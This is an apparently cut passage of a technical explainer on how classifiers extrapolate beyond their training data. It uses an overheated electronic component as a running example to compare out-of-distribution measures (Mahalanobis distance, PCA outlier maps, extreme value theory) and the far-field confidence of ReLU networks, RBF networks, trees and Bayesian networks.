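Ignoring new variation worked for the photographs because pixelating a picture of a frog doesn't change the correct label. Izmailov and colleagues also measured accuracy, which depends on whether a network picks the right label, not on whether it is less confident when it might be wrong. Salt corrodes metal and conducts electricity when wet, so ignoring it here would be a mistake. We can't tell these cases apart from the training data alone, since neither the corner pixels nor the salt ever varied, so we have to know whether the input could affect the label.

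The reason an input never varied also matters. The corner pixels are black because people write digits in the middle of the image. A laboratory may have kept salt away from its components because salt would have ruined them. If people deliberately held an input constant, a change in it is more worrying than a change in one that just happened to stay the same.

An ordinary ensemble gives no warning about salt if every member has learned to ignore it. But Izmailov and colleagues point out that without a penalty on large weights, weights that never affect the training predictions keep their random starting values, so the members would respond differently to salt. A routine training setting, chosen without regard to salt, can therefore determine whether the ensemble ignores salt or gives uncertain predictions because of it.

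A reasonable compromise is to keep the label that the familiar inputs support but lower the confidence, as the linear model does. This works well when there are few untested inputs and most of them could matter. But with thousands of pixels, something harmless will nearly always be new, so the model would be unsure about almost everything.

### Why predicting a number is different

Heiss, Weissteiner and colleagues (2022), in *NOMU*, set out five criteria for epistemic uncertainty in networks that predict a number:

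- It is never negative.
- It is zero at the training examples if their labels contain no noise.
- It grows with distance from the training examples.
- Features that strongly affect predictions count more towards that distance.
- Wherever the training distribution supplies inputs, it disappears as the number of examples grows without limit.

They illustrate the role of influential features with a network that recognizes facial expressions. A photograph with a very different mouth and eyes should make the network much less certain than one with a new background colour, even if the new background changes the pixel values more.

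Predictive power doesn't settle the dispute about salt, though, because a background has no predictive power in the training data whether it varied without affecting the expression or was always white.

Temperature is the most influential feature for the component, so these criteria imply that uncertainty should rise quickly with temperature. This makes sense for predicting how many seconds the component will last, but not for predicting whether it fails.

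In their paper on classification, Heiss and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two. They suspect that the criteria for predicting numbers don't directly apply to epistemic uncertainty about labels, but do describe the spread of an ensemble's logits quite well.

Suppose the logit slopes of an ensemble's members range from 2 to 4 in one direction and from −1 to 1 in another. The spread of the logits is then the same in both directions and grows in proportion to distance.

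| Distance | Spread of logits in either direction | Spread of probabilities, slopes 2 to 4 | Spread of probabilities, slopes −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.9999 |

At a distance of 10, members with slopes from 2 to 4 give logits between 20 and 40. These logits differ widely, but all of them mean near-certain failure. When the slopes have different signs, the same spread of logits means that some members predict near-certain failure and others near-certain survival. Heiss and colleagues observed the first pattern in networks trained on synthetic data, where the logits spread out with distance while the probabilities converged.

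Their correction method, JUCAL, can change this by multiplying each member's difference from the average logit by a constant. In the temperature and humidity example, tripling these differences lowers the limiting confidence for heat from 0.9999 to 0.96, and multiplying them by six lowers it to 0.83. The more usual correction, dividing all the logits by a constant, doesn't change the limit because it shrinks the slope and the uncertainty about it by the same factor.

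Heiss and colleagues suggest that a suitable factor could keep epistemic uncertainty almost constant along the trend while letting it rise quickly in other directions, which would fit their example well. But JUCAL chooses the factor using held-out examples, and if these also stop at 120 °C, they can't show whether the trend continues to 500 °C.

### When only the direction matters

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare, very large values, offers another way to extrapolate. Jalalzai, Clémençon and Sabourin (2018), in *On Binary Classification in Extreme Regions*, proved that, under certain conditions, the best classifier for very large inputs uses only their direction.

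Each input has a size, which is its distance from zero, and a direction. The main condition is regular variation. Among inputs larger than a threshold t, the share larger than r × t approaches r^(−α) as t grows, where α is the tail index, and the distribution of directions approaches a fixed one. If α is 1, about half of the inputs above a high threshold are more than twice the threshold, and about a tenth are more than ten times the threshold. Extreme inputs are therefore rare but not surprising, as with large insurance losses.

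The inputs with each label must satisfy this condition with the same tail index. Inputs with label A and inputs with label B then become rarer at the same rate as we move outwards. If A is three times as common as B among large inputs in some direction, it is still three times as common twice as far out. In general, far from zero,

probability of A in direction θ = p φ_A(θ) / (p φ_A(θ) + (1 − p) φ_B(θ))

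where p is the overall share of A, and φ_A(θ) and φ_B(θ) measure how common the direction θ is among large inputs with each label. The size has cancelled out. In a direction where A is three times as common, its probability stays at 0.75, instead of approaching 1 as in a logistic model or 0.5 as in a model designed to be unsure far from the data. The remaining uncertainty is aleatoric.

This suggests a simple procedure:

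1. Use ranks to put all the input variables on a common scale, so that a value exceeded by 1% of the examples becomes 100.
2. Keep only the k largest examples.
3. Train a classifier on their directions and ignore their sizes.

Jalalzai and colleagues suggest setting k to the square root of the number of examples by default. They prove that the error from limited data shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k. With 10,000 examples, this default gives k = 100, so the guarantee is about as strong as one would expect from 100 examples.

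In simulations with 10,000 training examples and k = 100, an ordinary random forest, which combines many decision trees, made more errors as the test inputs became more extreme. A forest trained only on directions extrapolated better. The result was similar on a dataset about the location of proteins in bacteria, but that dataset has only 336 examples. After setting a third aside for testing, the researchers treated 100 of the remaining 224 as extreme, so many of those were fairly ordinary.

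Choosing k is difficult, because a small k leaves little data while a large one includes examples for which size still matters. Aghbalou, Bertail and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-validation for Extreme Value Analysis*, prove error bounds for testing such classifiers on held-out extreme examples. Their analysis covers errors above a chosen threshold but not how far those differ from the errors infinitely far out. They cite a result that this gap is roughly proportional to the share of examples kept, at least for some standard heavy-tailed distributions.

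*Weak Signals and Heavy Tails* (Clémençon and Sabourin, 2026) describes how the theory has also been useful for text. Researchers trained a network to turn Amazon and Yelp reviews into lists of numbers with heavy tails. They could then multiply a review's numbers by a factor greater than 1 and convert the result into a new review with the same label. Adding these new reviews to the training data improved classification. The researchers designed the representation to satisfy the theory's condition, which is easier than finding a real-world process that does.

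### What this means for the overheated component

The component violates one of the main conditions, that both labels remain present among the largest inputs. Clémençon and Sabourin set aside the case in which one label takes over far out, calling it "almost trivial". There, one can always predict the label that takes over, but we need prior knowledge or a reliable trend to know that this label is failure.

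The theory also assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. In *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) explain that an extreme input is a rare product of the same process that will eventually appear. For example, a factory whose machines occasionally overheat might produce a reading of 500 °C. A fire or a broken thermometer is a different process, and the training data contain no information about how often either leads to failure.

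With a single positive input, such as temperature in kelvin, every example has the same direction, so a classifier that uses only directions must give all extreme inputs the same label. The best choice is the most common label among the k largest examples. If the 59 hottest components all failed, the classifier predicts failure at 500 °C. This is close to the earlier argument from monotonicity, which extended a lower bound of 0.95 to every higher temperature. But that argument relies on the failure rate not falling beyond the data, while extreme value theory requires it to settle at a constant value.

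Another problem with ranks is that 121 °C and 500 °C get the same one, because both are hotter than every training example. This does no harm if distance no longer matters past 120 °C, but it still matters for solder, which hasn't melted at that temperature.

The original proof ignored the errors from estimating the common scale. *Concentration bounds for the empirical angular measure with statistical learning applications* (2021) extends the theory to inputs whose unknown distributions have to be estimated with ranks. According to Clémençon and Sabourin, the guarantee then covers only directions in which all the input variables are large together. It excludes inputs that are extreme in one variable and ordinary in the others, such as a very hot component with normal humidity and current.

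Even where the theory applies, a classifier can learn the right label for a direction only if some of the k largest examples lie in or near that direction. It will still label a large input from any other direction, without indicating that the label is a guess. Clémençon and Sabourin describe a separate check that could help by treating an input as an anomaly if its direction is unusual among inputs of similarly large size.

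## Measuring which kind of novelty an input has

To treat a very hot component differently from a salty one, a system has to measure in which way an input is unusual, and one distance score is not enough for that. Suppose the engineers recorded each component's temperature and the current through it, then standardised both inputs by subtracting the training average and dividing by the standard deviation, so 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Both inputs range from −3 to 3 in the training data, and their correlation is 0.95, because components that carry more current usually run hotter.

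The temperatures still run from 10 °C to 120 °C, so one unit is about 18 °C. A component at (4, 4) is at 138 °C and carries an equally extreme current, which puts it outside both ranges. A component at (2, −2) is at about 102 °C but carries unusually little current. Both values are within their ranges, but the combination is very strange, so something other than the current is probably heating the component.

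### Range checks and new combinations

The simplest test checks whether each variable in an input falls between that variable's lowest and highest values in the training data. It flags (4, 4) but passes (2, −2). *Predicting to new environments* (2012) warns ecologists about inputs like (2, −2), which are inside the range of every variable but outside the region the data cover. Such inputs are easy to miss in plots of a model's behaviour.

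Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. If μ is the average training input and Σ is the covariance matrix, the squared distance of an input x is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

For two standardised inputs a and b with correlation ρ, this becomes

d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.95, the squared distance of (4, 4) is 1.6 / 0.0975, or about 16, and that of (2, −2) is 15.6 / 0.0975, or 160. By this measure, (2, −2), the component inside both ranges, is therefore much more unusual than (4, 4), the one outside them.

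Statisticians use a closely related number, leverage, to find hidden extrapolation in linear regression. With n training examples,

leverage = 1/n + d² / (n − 1)

The variance of the regression's estimate at an input equals the input's leverage times the variance of the noise. If a new input has more leverage than any training example, the regression is extrapolating, even if each of the input's values is within the training range. With 101 examples, the average training leverage here is 0.03. The leverage of (4, 4) is 0.17 and that of (2, −2) is 1.61, so the estimate at (2, −2) is less precise than a single noisy measurement would be.

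But Mahalanobis distance alone doesn't show whether an unusual input continues the familiar pattern or breaks it. A component at (12.5, 12.5), about 294 °C with a matching current, has the same squared distance of 160 as one at (2, −2), even though the first continues the pattern a long way and the second breaks it.

### An ecological tool that separates the two

Ecologists have this problem when they use records of where a species lives to predict where else it could live. Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014), in *Here be dragons*, introduced a tool called ExDet that gives separate scores for new ranges and new combinations. The documentation of a free implementation, GRASS's *r.exdet*, explains how they work:

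- The first score adds up how far each variable lies outside its range. It is zero if all of them are inside and negative otherwise.
- The second score uses Mahalanobis distance to examine places that are inside every range. A value above 1 indicates a new combination.

Mesgaran and colleagues tested the tool on *Acacia cyclops*, an Australian shrub that people have introduced to many other countries. Worldwide, 10,785 places had a climate within the range of every variable, but 6,617 of them (61%) had unusual combinations of values. A range check alone would have classed all 6,617 as familiar.

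The tool also identifies the variable most responsible for the novelty. For a new combination, this is the variable whose removal reduces the Mahalanobis distance most. This doesn't single out a variable for (2, −2), because the novelty is in the relationship between temperature and current, and removing either one reduces the squared distance from 160 to 4.

Chen, Liang and Feng used simulations in *Quantifying uncertainties of ecological forecasting under climate change* to measure how much each kind of novelty affects prediction error. Errors doubled either when the inputs moved moderately beyond their training values or when the correlation between the inputs changed by more than 0.9. A changed correlation added less error when the inputs were already out of range. However, these models predicted numbers, and a large error in a number doesn't necessarily change a classifier's label.

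### Two distances from principal component analysis

Sorting inputs by range can miss a new combination when the input is also out of range. For example, a component at (6, 2) is outside the temperature range and has too little current for its temperature, but a tool that looks for new combinations only inside the ranges would report just the first problem. Principal component analysis (PCA) can measure both.

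The first component in PCA is the direction in which the training inputs vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the earlier ones. In our example, the first component is "hotter with more current", with a variance of 1.95, and the second is "hotter with less current", with a variance of 0.05. The first accounts for 97.5% of the total variance, so an analyst might keep it and drop the second. The components kept span a subspace, which here is a line.

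Hubert, Rousseeuw and Vanden Branden (2005), in *ROBPCA*, give each input two scores:

score distance = √(t₁²/l₁ + … + t_k²/l_k)

orthogonal distance = length of the part of the input that the k kept components leave out

Here t₁ is the input's position along the first component, measured from the centre of the data, and l₁ is the variance of the data along that component. The score distance measures how far out the input is within the subspace, and the orthogonal distance measures how far it is from the subspace. Hubert and colleagues plot one against the other in an "outlier map". They set each cut-off so that about 2.5% of ordinary inputs would exceed it. In our example, the cut-offs are 2.24 for the score distance and about 0.5 for the orthogonal distance.

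| Component | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Score distance | Orthogonal distance | Type on the outlier map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | Regular |
| (4, 4) | 16 | 4.1 | 0 | Good leverage point |
| (12.5, 12.5) | 160 | 12.7 | 0 | Good leverage point |
| (2, −2) | 160 | 0 | 2.8 | Orthogonal outlier |
| (6, 2) | 176 | 4.1 | 2.8 | Bad leverage point |

A leverage point is far from the other data within the subspace. It is "good" if it stays close to the subspace and "bad" if it doesn't. An orthogonal outlier is far from the subspace, but its position within the subspace is ordinary.

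### When outliers shape the map

Strange examples already in the training data can pull the components towards themselves. Hubert and colleagues show this with the infrared spectra of 39 gasoline samples, six of which contained added alcohol. Ordinary PCA flagged only one of the six, and only barely. Their robust version, which fits the components to the majority of the data, clearly flagged all six.

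An outlier's type can also depend on which kind of PCA is used. In a dataset of 111 cars, five had the value −2 for rear headroom, luggage space and two other measurements. A car can't have negative headroom, so these were presumably codes for missing values. Robust PCA classed the five cars as bad leverage points, but ordinary PCA classed them as good ones because they had pulled its components towards them. If a few false readings get into the component data, ordinary PCA could similarly make later false readings appear to continue the normal pattern.

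In a third dataset, of X-ray spectra from 180 glass samples, robust PCA separated out a large group that ordinary PCA had missed. The difference came from the instrument rather than the glass, because someone had cleaned the detector's window before measuring the last 38 samples.

The cut-offs also need care when variables are skewed. Electrical currents and pollution levels, for example, often have a long tail of high values that are perfectly ordinary. Hubert, Rousseeuw and Verdonck (2008), in *Robust PCA for skewed data and its outlier map*, point out that methods such as ROBPCA tend to flag too many points in such data, and propose a version that handles skew.

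### The main direction need not be the label's direction

PCA uses only the inputs, so its first principal component may be unrelated to the label. Suppose components fail when they are hotter than their current would make them, perhaps because their cooling is blocked. Failure then depends on temperature minus current, a direction that contains only 2.5% of the variance. The "good" leverage point at (4, 4) is then no more likely to fail than an average component. The orthogonal outlier at (2, −2) is extremely far along the trend towards failure.

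It is therefore better to start from the trend that the classifier learned. Let w be the slopes of a linear logit. The input's position along the trend is

s = w · (x − μ)

Subtracting the part of x that points along w and measuring what is left gives misleading results when inputs are correlated. If only temperature affects the label, the remainder for (4, 4) is 4 units of current, which looks large even though very hot components normally carry a large current. The remainder for (2, −2) is only 2 units, even though it breaks this pattern.

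A better method is to compare the input with what the training data would lead us to expect at the same position on the trend:

expected input = μ + s Σw / (wᵀΣw)

The remainder is the difference between the actual and expected inputs. Its squared Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the remainder is, and s² / (wᵀΣw) measures how far the input has moved along the trend. The two add up exactly to the input's squared Mahalanobis distance.

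If only temperature matters, the expected current at a temperature of 4 is 0.95 × 4, or 3.8. An actual current of 4 differs by 0.2, which contributes 0.2² / 0.0975, or about 0.4. The next table splits each component's distance this way for both theories of failure.

| Component | Temperature causes failure: along trend | Temperature causes failure: remainder | Excess heat causes failure: along trend | Excess heat causes failure: remainder |
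|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 16 | 0.4 | 0 | 16 |
| (12.5, 12.5) | 156 | 4 | 0 | 160 |
| (2, −2) | 4 | 156 | 160 | 0 |
| (6, 2) | 36 | 140 | 160 | 16 |

The inputs and their total distances are the same under both theories, but what counts as continuing the trend differs. This matters because, as Heiss and colleagues argue, a known trend can support confidence only in its own direction.

The remainder becomes harder to interpret very far from the average. A component at 500 °C is almost 24 units above average. If its current is equally extreme, the remainder is about 14, well above the usual cut-off of 5, even though the component seems to follow the pattern perfectly. At this distance, a small error in the estimated correlation changes the remainder a lot.

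### How scaling changes the answer

Changing the units of an input doesn't affect its Mahalanobis distance, because the covariance matrix changes to match, but it can change the results of PCA. Hubert and colleagues show that their method gives the same scores if the data are shifted or rotated, but this result doesn't cover stretching one variable.

Suppose we add the weight of the circuit board, which is unrelated to the other inputs, and record it in units so small that its standard deviation is 10. Weight now accounts for 98% of the variance, so an analyst who keeps enough principal components to cover 90% keeps only weight. The component at (4, 4) on a board of average weight then has a score distance of zero and an orthogonal distance of 5.7. The choice of units has changed it from a good leverage point to an orthogonal outlier. If the analyst standardises all three inputs first, the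 same 90% rule keeps two principal components, and (4, 4) is a good leverage point again.

Salt never varied in the training data, so standardising it would mean dividing by zero, and Mahalanobis distance can't be computed because the covariance matrix has no inverse. The orthogonal distance still measures a change in salt, but someone has to decide how many grams of salt are equivalent to one standard deviation of temperature.

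### What a deep network's features leave out

For images, researchers usually measure these distances on a network's features (the numbers in its last layer before the logits) rather than on pixels. This works only if the features preserve what is new about the image.

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, trained networks on one of five image collections and used the other four as unfamiliar data. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one. Confidence alone scored 88.4% on average, and a measure of how dense the training data are around the image in feature space scored 92.6%.

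Pearce and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point improvement to images whose features are far from those of the training data but that still get high confidence, and to familiar images whose labels are unclear. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar images have nearly the same features. They conclude that overlap causes more failures than extrapolation.

The average hides a large difference between collections:

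| Training images | Points lost to extrapolation and unclear labels | Points lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| Objects, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| Objects, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.0 | 17.5 |

Extrapolation was the bigger problem for the two simplest collections. The overlap figures also include any failure of the density measure, so they may be too high. More importantly for the component, Pearce and colleagues used unrelated pictures with ordinary pixel values, not familiar inputs with one value greatly increased. They point out that such magnified inputs are the most obvious outliers when there are only a few input variables, and that confidence rises as the inputs are magnified. Their result therefore doesn't show that extrapolating a temperature is safe.

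### Does overlap persist in newer networks?

Pearce and colleagues found that overlap almost vanished in networks first trained on a large, varied image collection. More recent results are less encouraging. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and using Mahalanobis distance to separate new inputs from familiar ones gave a score of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

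They also trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to estimate the best result any detector could achieve. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, a network trained on internet-scale data, overlap between the two sets of features still reduced performance by over 5% on a difficult test. A more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, but a real detector's task is harder because it has to be trained without the unfamiliar images.

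This lack of advance knowledge hurts detection even when the features capture how unfamiliar images differ from familiar ones. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated the unfamiliar images, detection with Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealised training, a network trained on a narrow range of images discards every feature those images all share, because such features don't help distinguish one label from another. If a camera system were trained only on clean circuit boards, nothing in its training would lead it to represent the absence of salt.

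Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, measured the effect on eight narrow collections, such as satellite images and photographs of rocks. They split each image's features z into two parts:

z = Pz + (I − P)z

Pz is the part of z in the subspace that separates the known classes, and (I − P)z is the remainder. In ordinary trained networks, unfamiliar images had larger remainders on average in 38 of 40 tests. The signal was usually still present, but training had made it so small that it had little effect on standard distances.

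They then set each detector to catch 95% of images from unrelated sources and counted its false alarms on familiar images. With DINOv2's original features, Mahalanobis distance raised false alarms on 1.1% of familiar images. After further training on the narrow collections, the rate rose to 22.3%. This conflicts with the near-perfect results that Pearce and colleagues got from networks trained in the same two stages, also on narrow collections. The studies used different networks, test images and density measures, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflict.

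Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by also training a network to predict the part of DINOv2's features that doesn't distinguish the classes. For a ResNet-50 network, this cut false alarms from 25.6% to 13.9%. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that clustering each class's features more tightly harms detection.

The original DINOv2 features were poor at detecting new classes within the same collection, such as an unfamiliar type of rock, with false alarms on 81% of familiar images. So a system may need one set of features to recognise a different kind of image and another to recognise a new class.

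### What to do with each kind of novelty

Combining several scores can catch more unfamiliar inputs. In *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty*, Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021) created a small example with three clusters of unfamiliar points. Mahalanobis distance detected one cluster, the distance from PCA subspaces detected the same cluster and a second, and disagreement between the labels of neighbouring training examples detected the third. Two detectors that caught 63% and 96% of the points separately caught 99.5% together.

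Kaur and colleagues merge the scores into one number, which is sensible for deciding whether to reject an input, but deciding how confident to be about its label requires separate scores. The rules below use the distance along the label trend and the distance from the familiar combinations of inputs. The second distance can be measured with the remainder or, if the label trend lies within the PCA subspace, with the orthogonal distance. The examples assume that temperature causes failure.

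| Where the input is unusual | Example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1, 1) | Use the classifier's normal confidence. With a deep network, first check that its features would register the kinds of novelty that matter. |
| Far along the label trend only | (4, 4) | Check the reading. If it is right, keep the predicted label, and base the confidence on how well the direction or mechanism is known, not on the size of the logit. |
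| Far from the familiar combinations only | (2, −2), or a component with salt on it | Find out which input or relationship is new and whether it could affect the label. Lower the confidence if it could or if nobody knows. |
| Both | (6, 2), or a silicon carbide chip at 500 °C | Don't rely on the trend alone. Be confident only if the mechanism would still act despite the other change, and otherwise test a similar component or ask an expert. |

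## What common classifiers do far from their training data

Most classifiers' confidence doesn't reliably fall when the label becomes doubtful, which is one reason designers need separate novelty scores. Far from the training data, confidence depends mainly on how the fitted formula extends beyond the training range, and this varies by type of classifier. After training on components between 10 °C and 120 °C, some classifiers give failure at 500 °C a probability of practically 1, some give it 0.5, and others give it the same probability as for the hottest training components.

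### ReLU networks become certain in almost every direction

A ReLU network consists of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs with certain weights, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it isn't. With temperature T as the only input, the network's logit is a line that bends wherever a unit switches on or off. Here are two very small networks that predict failure:

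logit A = −4 + 0.1 × max(0, T − 60) + 0.2 × max(0, T − 95)

logit B = logit A − 0.4 × max(0, T − 118)

The networks are identical up to 118 °C, where B has one extra bend near the edge of the training data. At 120 °C, the predicted probability of failure is 0.999 for A and 0.998 for B, so hardly any test within the training range could tell them apart. But at 500 °C, the extra bend changes the prediction from near-certain failure to near-certain survival. A's logit is 121, which puts the chance of survival below 1 in 10^52, while B's is about −32, which puts the chance of failure at about 2 in 10^14.

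Hein and colleagues prove that this kind of certainty is nearly unavoidable. Their argument has three steps:

1. The units divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every label's logit is a linear function of the input.
2. These regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves one can never come back to it. Since there are only finitely many, a path that goes on forever must eventually stay in one region.
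3. In that last region, each logit changes at a constant rate. The label whose logit rises fastest pulls away from the others without limit, and its probability tends to 1.

The exceptions are directions in which the leading labels' logits change at exactly the same rate. Hein and colleagues think normal training is very unlikely to produce a whole region where two labels' logits have identical slopes.

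Network A's answer is probably right for an ordinary component, but the proof applies equally to directions we know nothing about. If training leaves the network with a tiny negative weight for salt, enough salt will push its predicted probability of survival close to 1. That weight may just be left over from the random numbers that training started with.

The slope in the last region need not be arbitrary, though. Heiss and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that ReLU networks continue the local trend at the edge of the data, or a broader trend if training penalizes large weights more strongly. Network B continues a very local trend. A stronger penalty would make its last bend less likely, which helps if the broader trend continues beyond the data.

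### Dividing the logits only delays the problem

The usual correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same constant. (The name is unrelated to the component's temperature.) The earlier logistic model has a logit of 80 at 500 °C. To lower its confidence there to 0.90, we would have to divide by about 36. At 120 °C, the logit would then fall from 4 to 0.11 and the probability of failure from 0.98 to 0.53, making the model nearly useless where it has data.

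Even dividing the classifier's scores by 36 would only move the problem further out, because the scores would still grow linearly and confidence would still tend to 1. Hein and colleagues point out that letting the classifier refuse uncertain cases doesn't help either, because it is confident in these cases.

### Networks that return to equal probabilities

A radial basis function (RBF) network behaves in the opposite way. It computes each logit by adding up bumps centred on the training examples:

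logit of label k at x = sum over the examples x_l of α_kl × exp(−γ × squared distance from x to x_l)

The coefficients α_kl come from training, and γ sets how quickly a bump fades. Far from every example, all the bumps are close to zero, so all the logits are too and every label gets the same probability. Hein and colleagues prove that with K labels, every probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest example satisfies

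r² ≥ (1/γ) × ln(α / ln(1 + Kε))

where α is the largest total difference between the coefficients of two labels.

Suppose each bump has a standard deviation of 10 °C, so γ is 1/200, and α is 10. With two labels, the classifier gives each a probability within 0.01 of 0.5 at any temperature more than 35 °C from the data, which already includes a component at 156 °C. Multiplying α by ten, to allow for a much more confident classifier, extends the 35 °C distance only to 41 °C.

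At 500 °C the answer is therefore 0.5, however many hot components failed in the tests. Hein and colleagues prove this property and treat it as desirable. It prevents unsupported certainty about salt, but it is wrong for the temperature of an ordinary component. A Gaussian process classifier treats the logit as a random curve whose values at neighbouring inputs are related. If it uses a similar bump to define which inputs are neighbours, it also returns to 0.5, for much the same reason.

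Hein and colleagues also propose a way to make ReLU networks less confident on unfamiliar images. They add images of noise to the training data, search near each one for the version that makes the network most confident, and train it to give all labels equal probabilities there. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. If we did the same for the component with random temperatures instead of noise, some would be near 500 °C, and the network would learn to give all labels equal probabilities there even though we know what that much heat does to the component.

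### Trees keep the value at the edge

A decision tree sorts inputs with a series of tests, such as whether the temperature is above 100 °C. Each path ends in a leaf, which gives a probability based on the training examples that reached it. The learning algorithm places its thresholds between training values, so none lies above 120 °C. A component at 500 °C therefore reaches the same leaf as the hottest training components.

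If that leaf contains 59 components and all of them failed, the tree gives failure a probability of 1. Many programs soften this by adding one imaginary example of each label, which gives 60/61, or 0.98. Either way, the extra 380 degrees don't change the prediction. The argument from monotonicity similarly applies the evidence at 120 °C to higher temperatures without strengthening it. However, the tree doesn't check that the relation is monotone. If the single hottest component survived and the tree made a leaf just for it, the tree would predict survival for every hotter component. A random forest reduces this risk by averaging many trees, but each tree's prediction still stays constant beyond the data.

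Trees are less safe when an untested input changes. None of the training components had any salt, so no threshold on salt can separate them and the tree never splits on it. Its confidence therefore stays the same when a component has salt, as if engineers had tested salt and found it harmless.

Flat predictions are a much bigger handicap when the target is a number. *TabularMath* (2026) tests models on tables made from school mathematics problems, including problems whose answers lie beyond the training range. Tree ensembles can't predict anything above the largest training answer, and got at most 0.2% of these problems right.

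Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, try to fix this by putting a Gaussian process in each leaf. Near the leaf's training examples, the tree predicts their average as usual. As the Mahalanobis distance d from the centre of the leaf grows, the Gaussian process takes over with weight

w = σ((d − τ) / s)

where σ is the sigmoid function, τ is the distance at which the two predictions count equally, and s controls how gradual the change is. In an artificial example with a rising trend, the ordinary tree flattened out beyond the data. The new version continued upwards, with a range of uncertainty that widened as it went.

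This is sensible for a number such as the seconds until failure, which we shouldn't expect to stay at its 120 °C value. Andonovikj and colleagues tested only numerical predictions. A widening range of logits would matter for a classifier only if it grew to include both positive and negative values.

Another feature of their trees that could be useful for classification is that each test uses a weighted sum of several inputs, with the weights sampled from a distribution. Far out in some direction, the branch an input takes depends only on the sign of the weighted sum in that direction. The input always takes the same branch if the samples agree on the sign, but the prediction mixes several leaves if they don't. Even a tree with constant leaves can therefore be more confident along a trend than across it.

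### What a distribution over the weights changes

The confidence of a Bayesian neural network with a Gaussian distribution over its weights approaches a limit below 1 as inputs get farther from the training data, as in the earlier example with heat and humidity. This happens because the average logit and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance.

In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) consider equal probabilities ideal far from the data. Confidence with a limit "strictly less than 1" can fall well short of that ideal, since the limit could still be 0.9999. They trace the remaining confidence to the finite number of ReLU units. After the last bend, the network is a straight line, and only its slope is uncertain.

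Their remedy is to add infinitely many possible bends to the logit, spaced evenly out to any distance. The further an input is from the data, the more bends the logit may have gone through, so its variance grows with the cube of the distance r instead of the square. The standard deviation is then proportional to r^1.5 while the average logit is still proportional to r, so the ratio of the average to the standard deviation shrinks like 1/√r and the class probabilities become equal in the limit. The added variance is negligible near the training data and doesn't change the average logit, so engineers can add it to a trained network without losing accuracy.

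To see how quickly this works, suppose the temperature slope is 3 with a variance of 0.25, as before, and the bends add a variance of r³/30 to the logit.

| Distance | Confidence without the bends | Confidence with the bends |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.9999 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.57 |

In standardised units, 500 °C is about 24 units from the average training temperature. The confidence of 0.99 there is quite reasonable, but with 300 times as much added variance it would be about 0.58. No component will ever be 10,000 units too hot, so the guarantee about the limit matters less for this component than the rate at which bends accumulate. Choosing that rate means making an assumption about how often real trends change course.

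Returning to 0.5 doesn't suit a problem with a known trend, because a model that does so must eventually break the rule that heat never makes failure less likely. The model also allows for bends in both directions, including those an engineer would rule out. Kristiadi and colleagues also chose a formula that adds uncertainty whenever any single input is far from the data. The formula treats temperature and salt alike, although the added uncertainty is justified only for salt.

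### Uncertainty scores that stop changing

One might hope that an ensemble's uncertainty scores would reveal a distant input even if its confidence doesn't. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, studied what happens when a single input grows without limit and the others stay fixed, as when a component gets hotter and nothing else changes. They considered four scores:

- the highest probability that the classifier gives to any label;
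- the variance of the members' probabilities;
- the entropy of the average prediction;
- the mutual information, which stands for epistemic uncertainty.

In ReLU networks, each score provably settles at a fixed value as an input grows. This holds for single networks, ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, which makes repeated predictions while randomly switching off parts of one network. The proof assumes that in the outermost region, every input has some effect on every logit. This assumption can fail, for instance when the boundary between two labels runs parallel to the growing input. In one two-dimensional example, it failed for about 6% of the plotted points.

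Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these scores can't reliably detect OOD inputs, because they extend a level of certainty from familiar inputs to unfamiliar ones. However, the fixed value can be high. If half of an ensemble's members slope upwards and half slope downwards, the mutual information settles at its maximum of 1 bit, which is a clear warning. In Ulmer and Cinà's plots, an ensemble trained to make its members differ had fewer large areas of constant certainty.

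If we only want to predict whether the component will fail, it matters little that the score stops changing, because both 300 °C and 500 °C mean failure. But we can't use that score to measure how far a temperature is outside the training data.

### How JUCAL stretches disagreement

JUCAL, the method of Heiss and colleagues, tries to correct the uncertainty of an ensemble that somebody has already trained. It uses two constants, c₁ and c₂:

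1. Divide every member's logits by c₁. A value above 1 makes each member less sure, which mainly raises aleatoric uncertainty.
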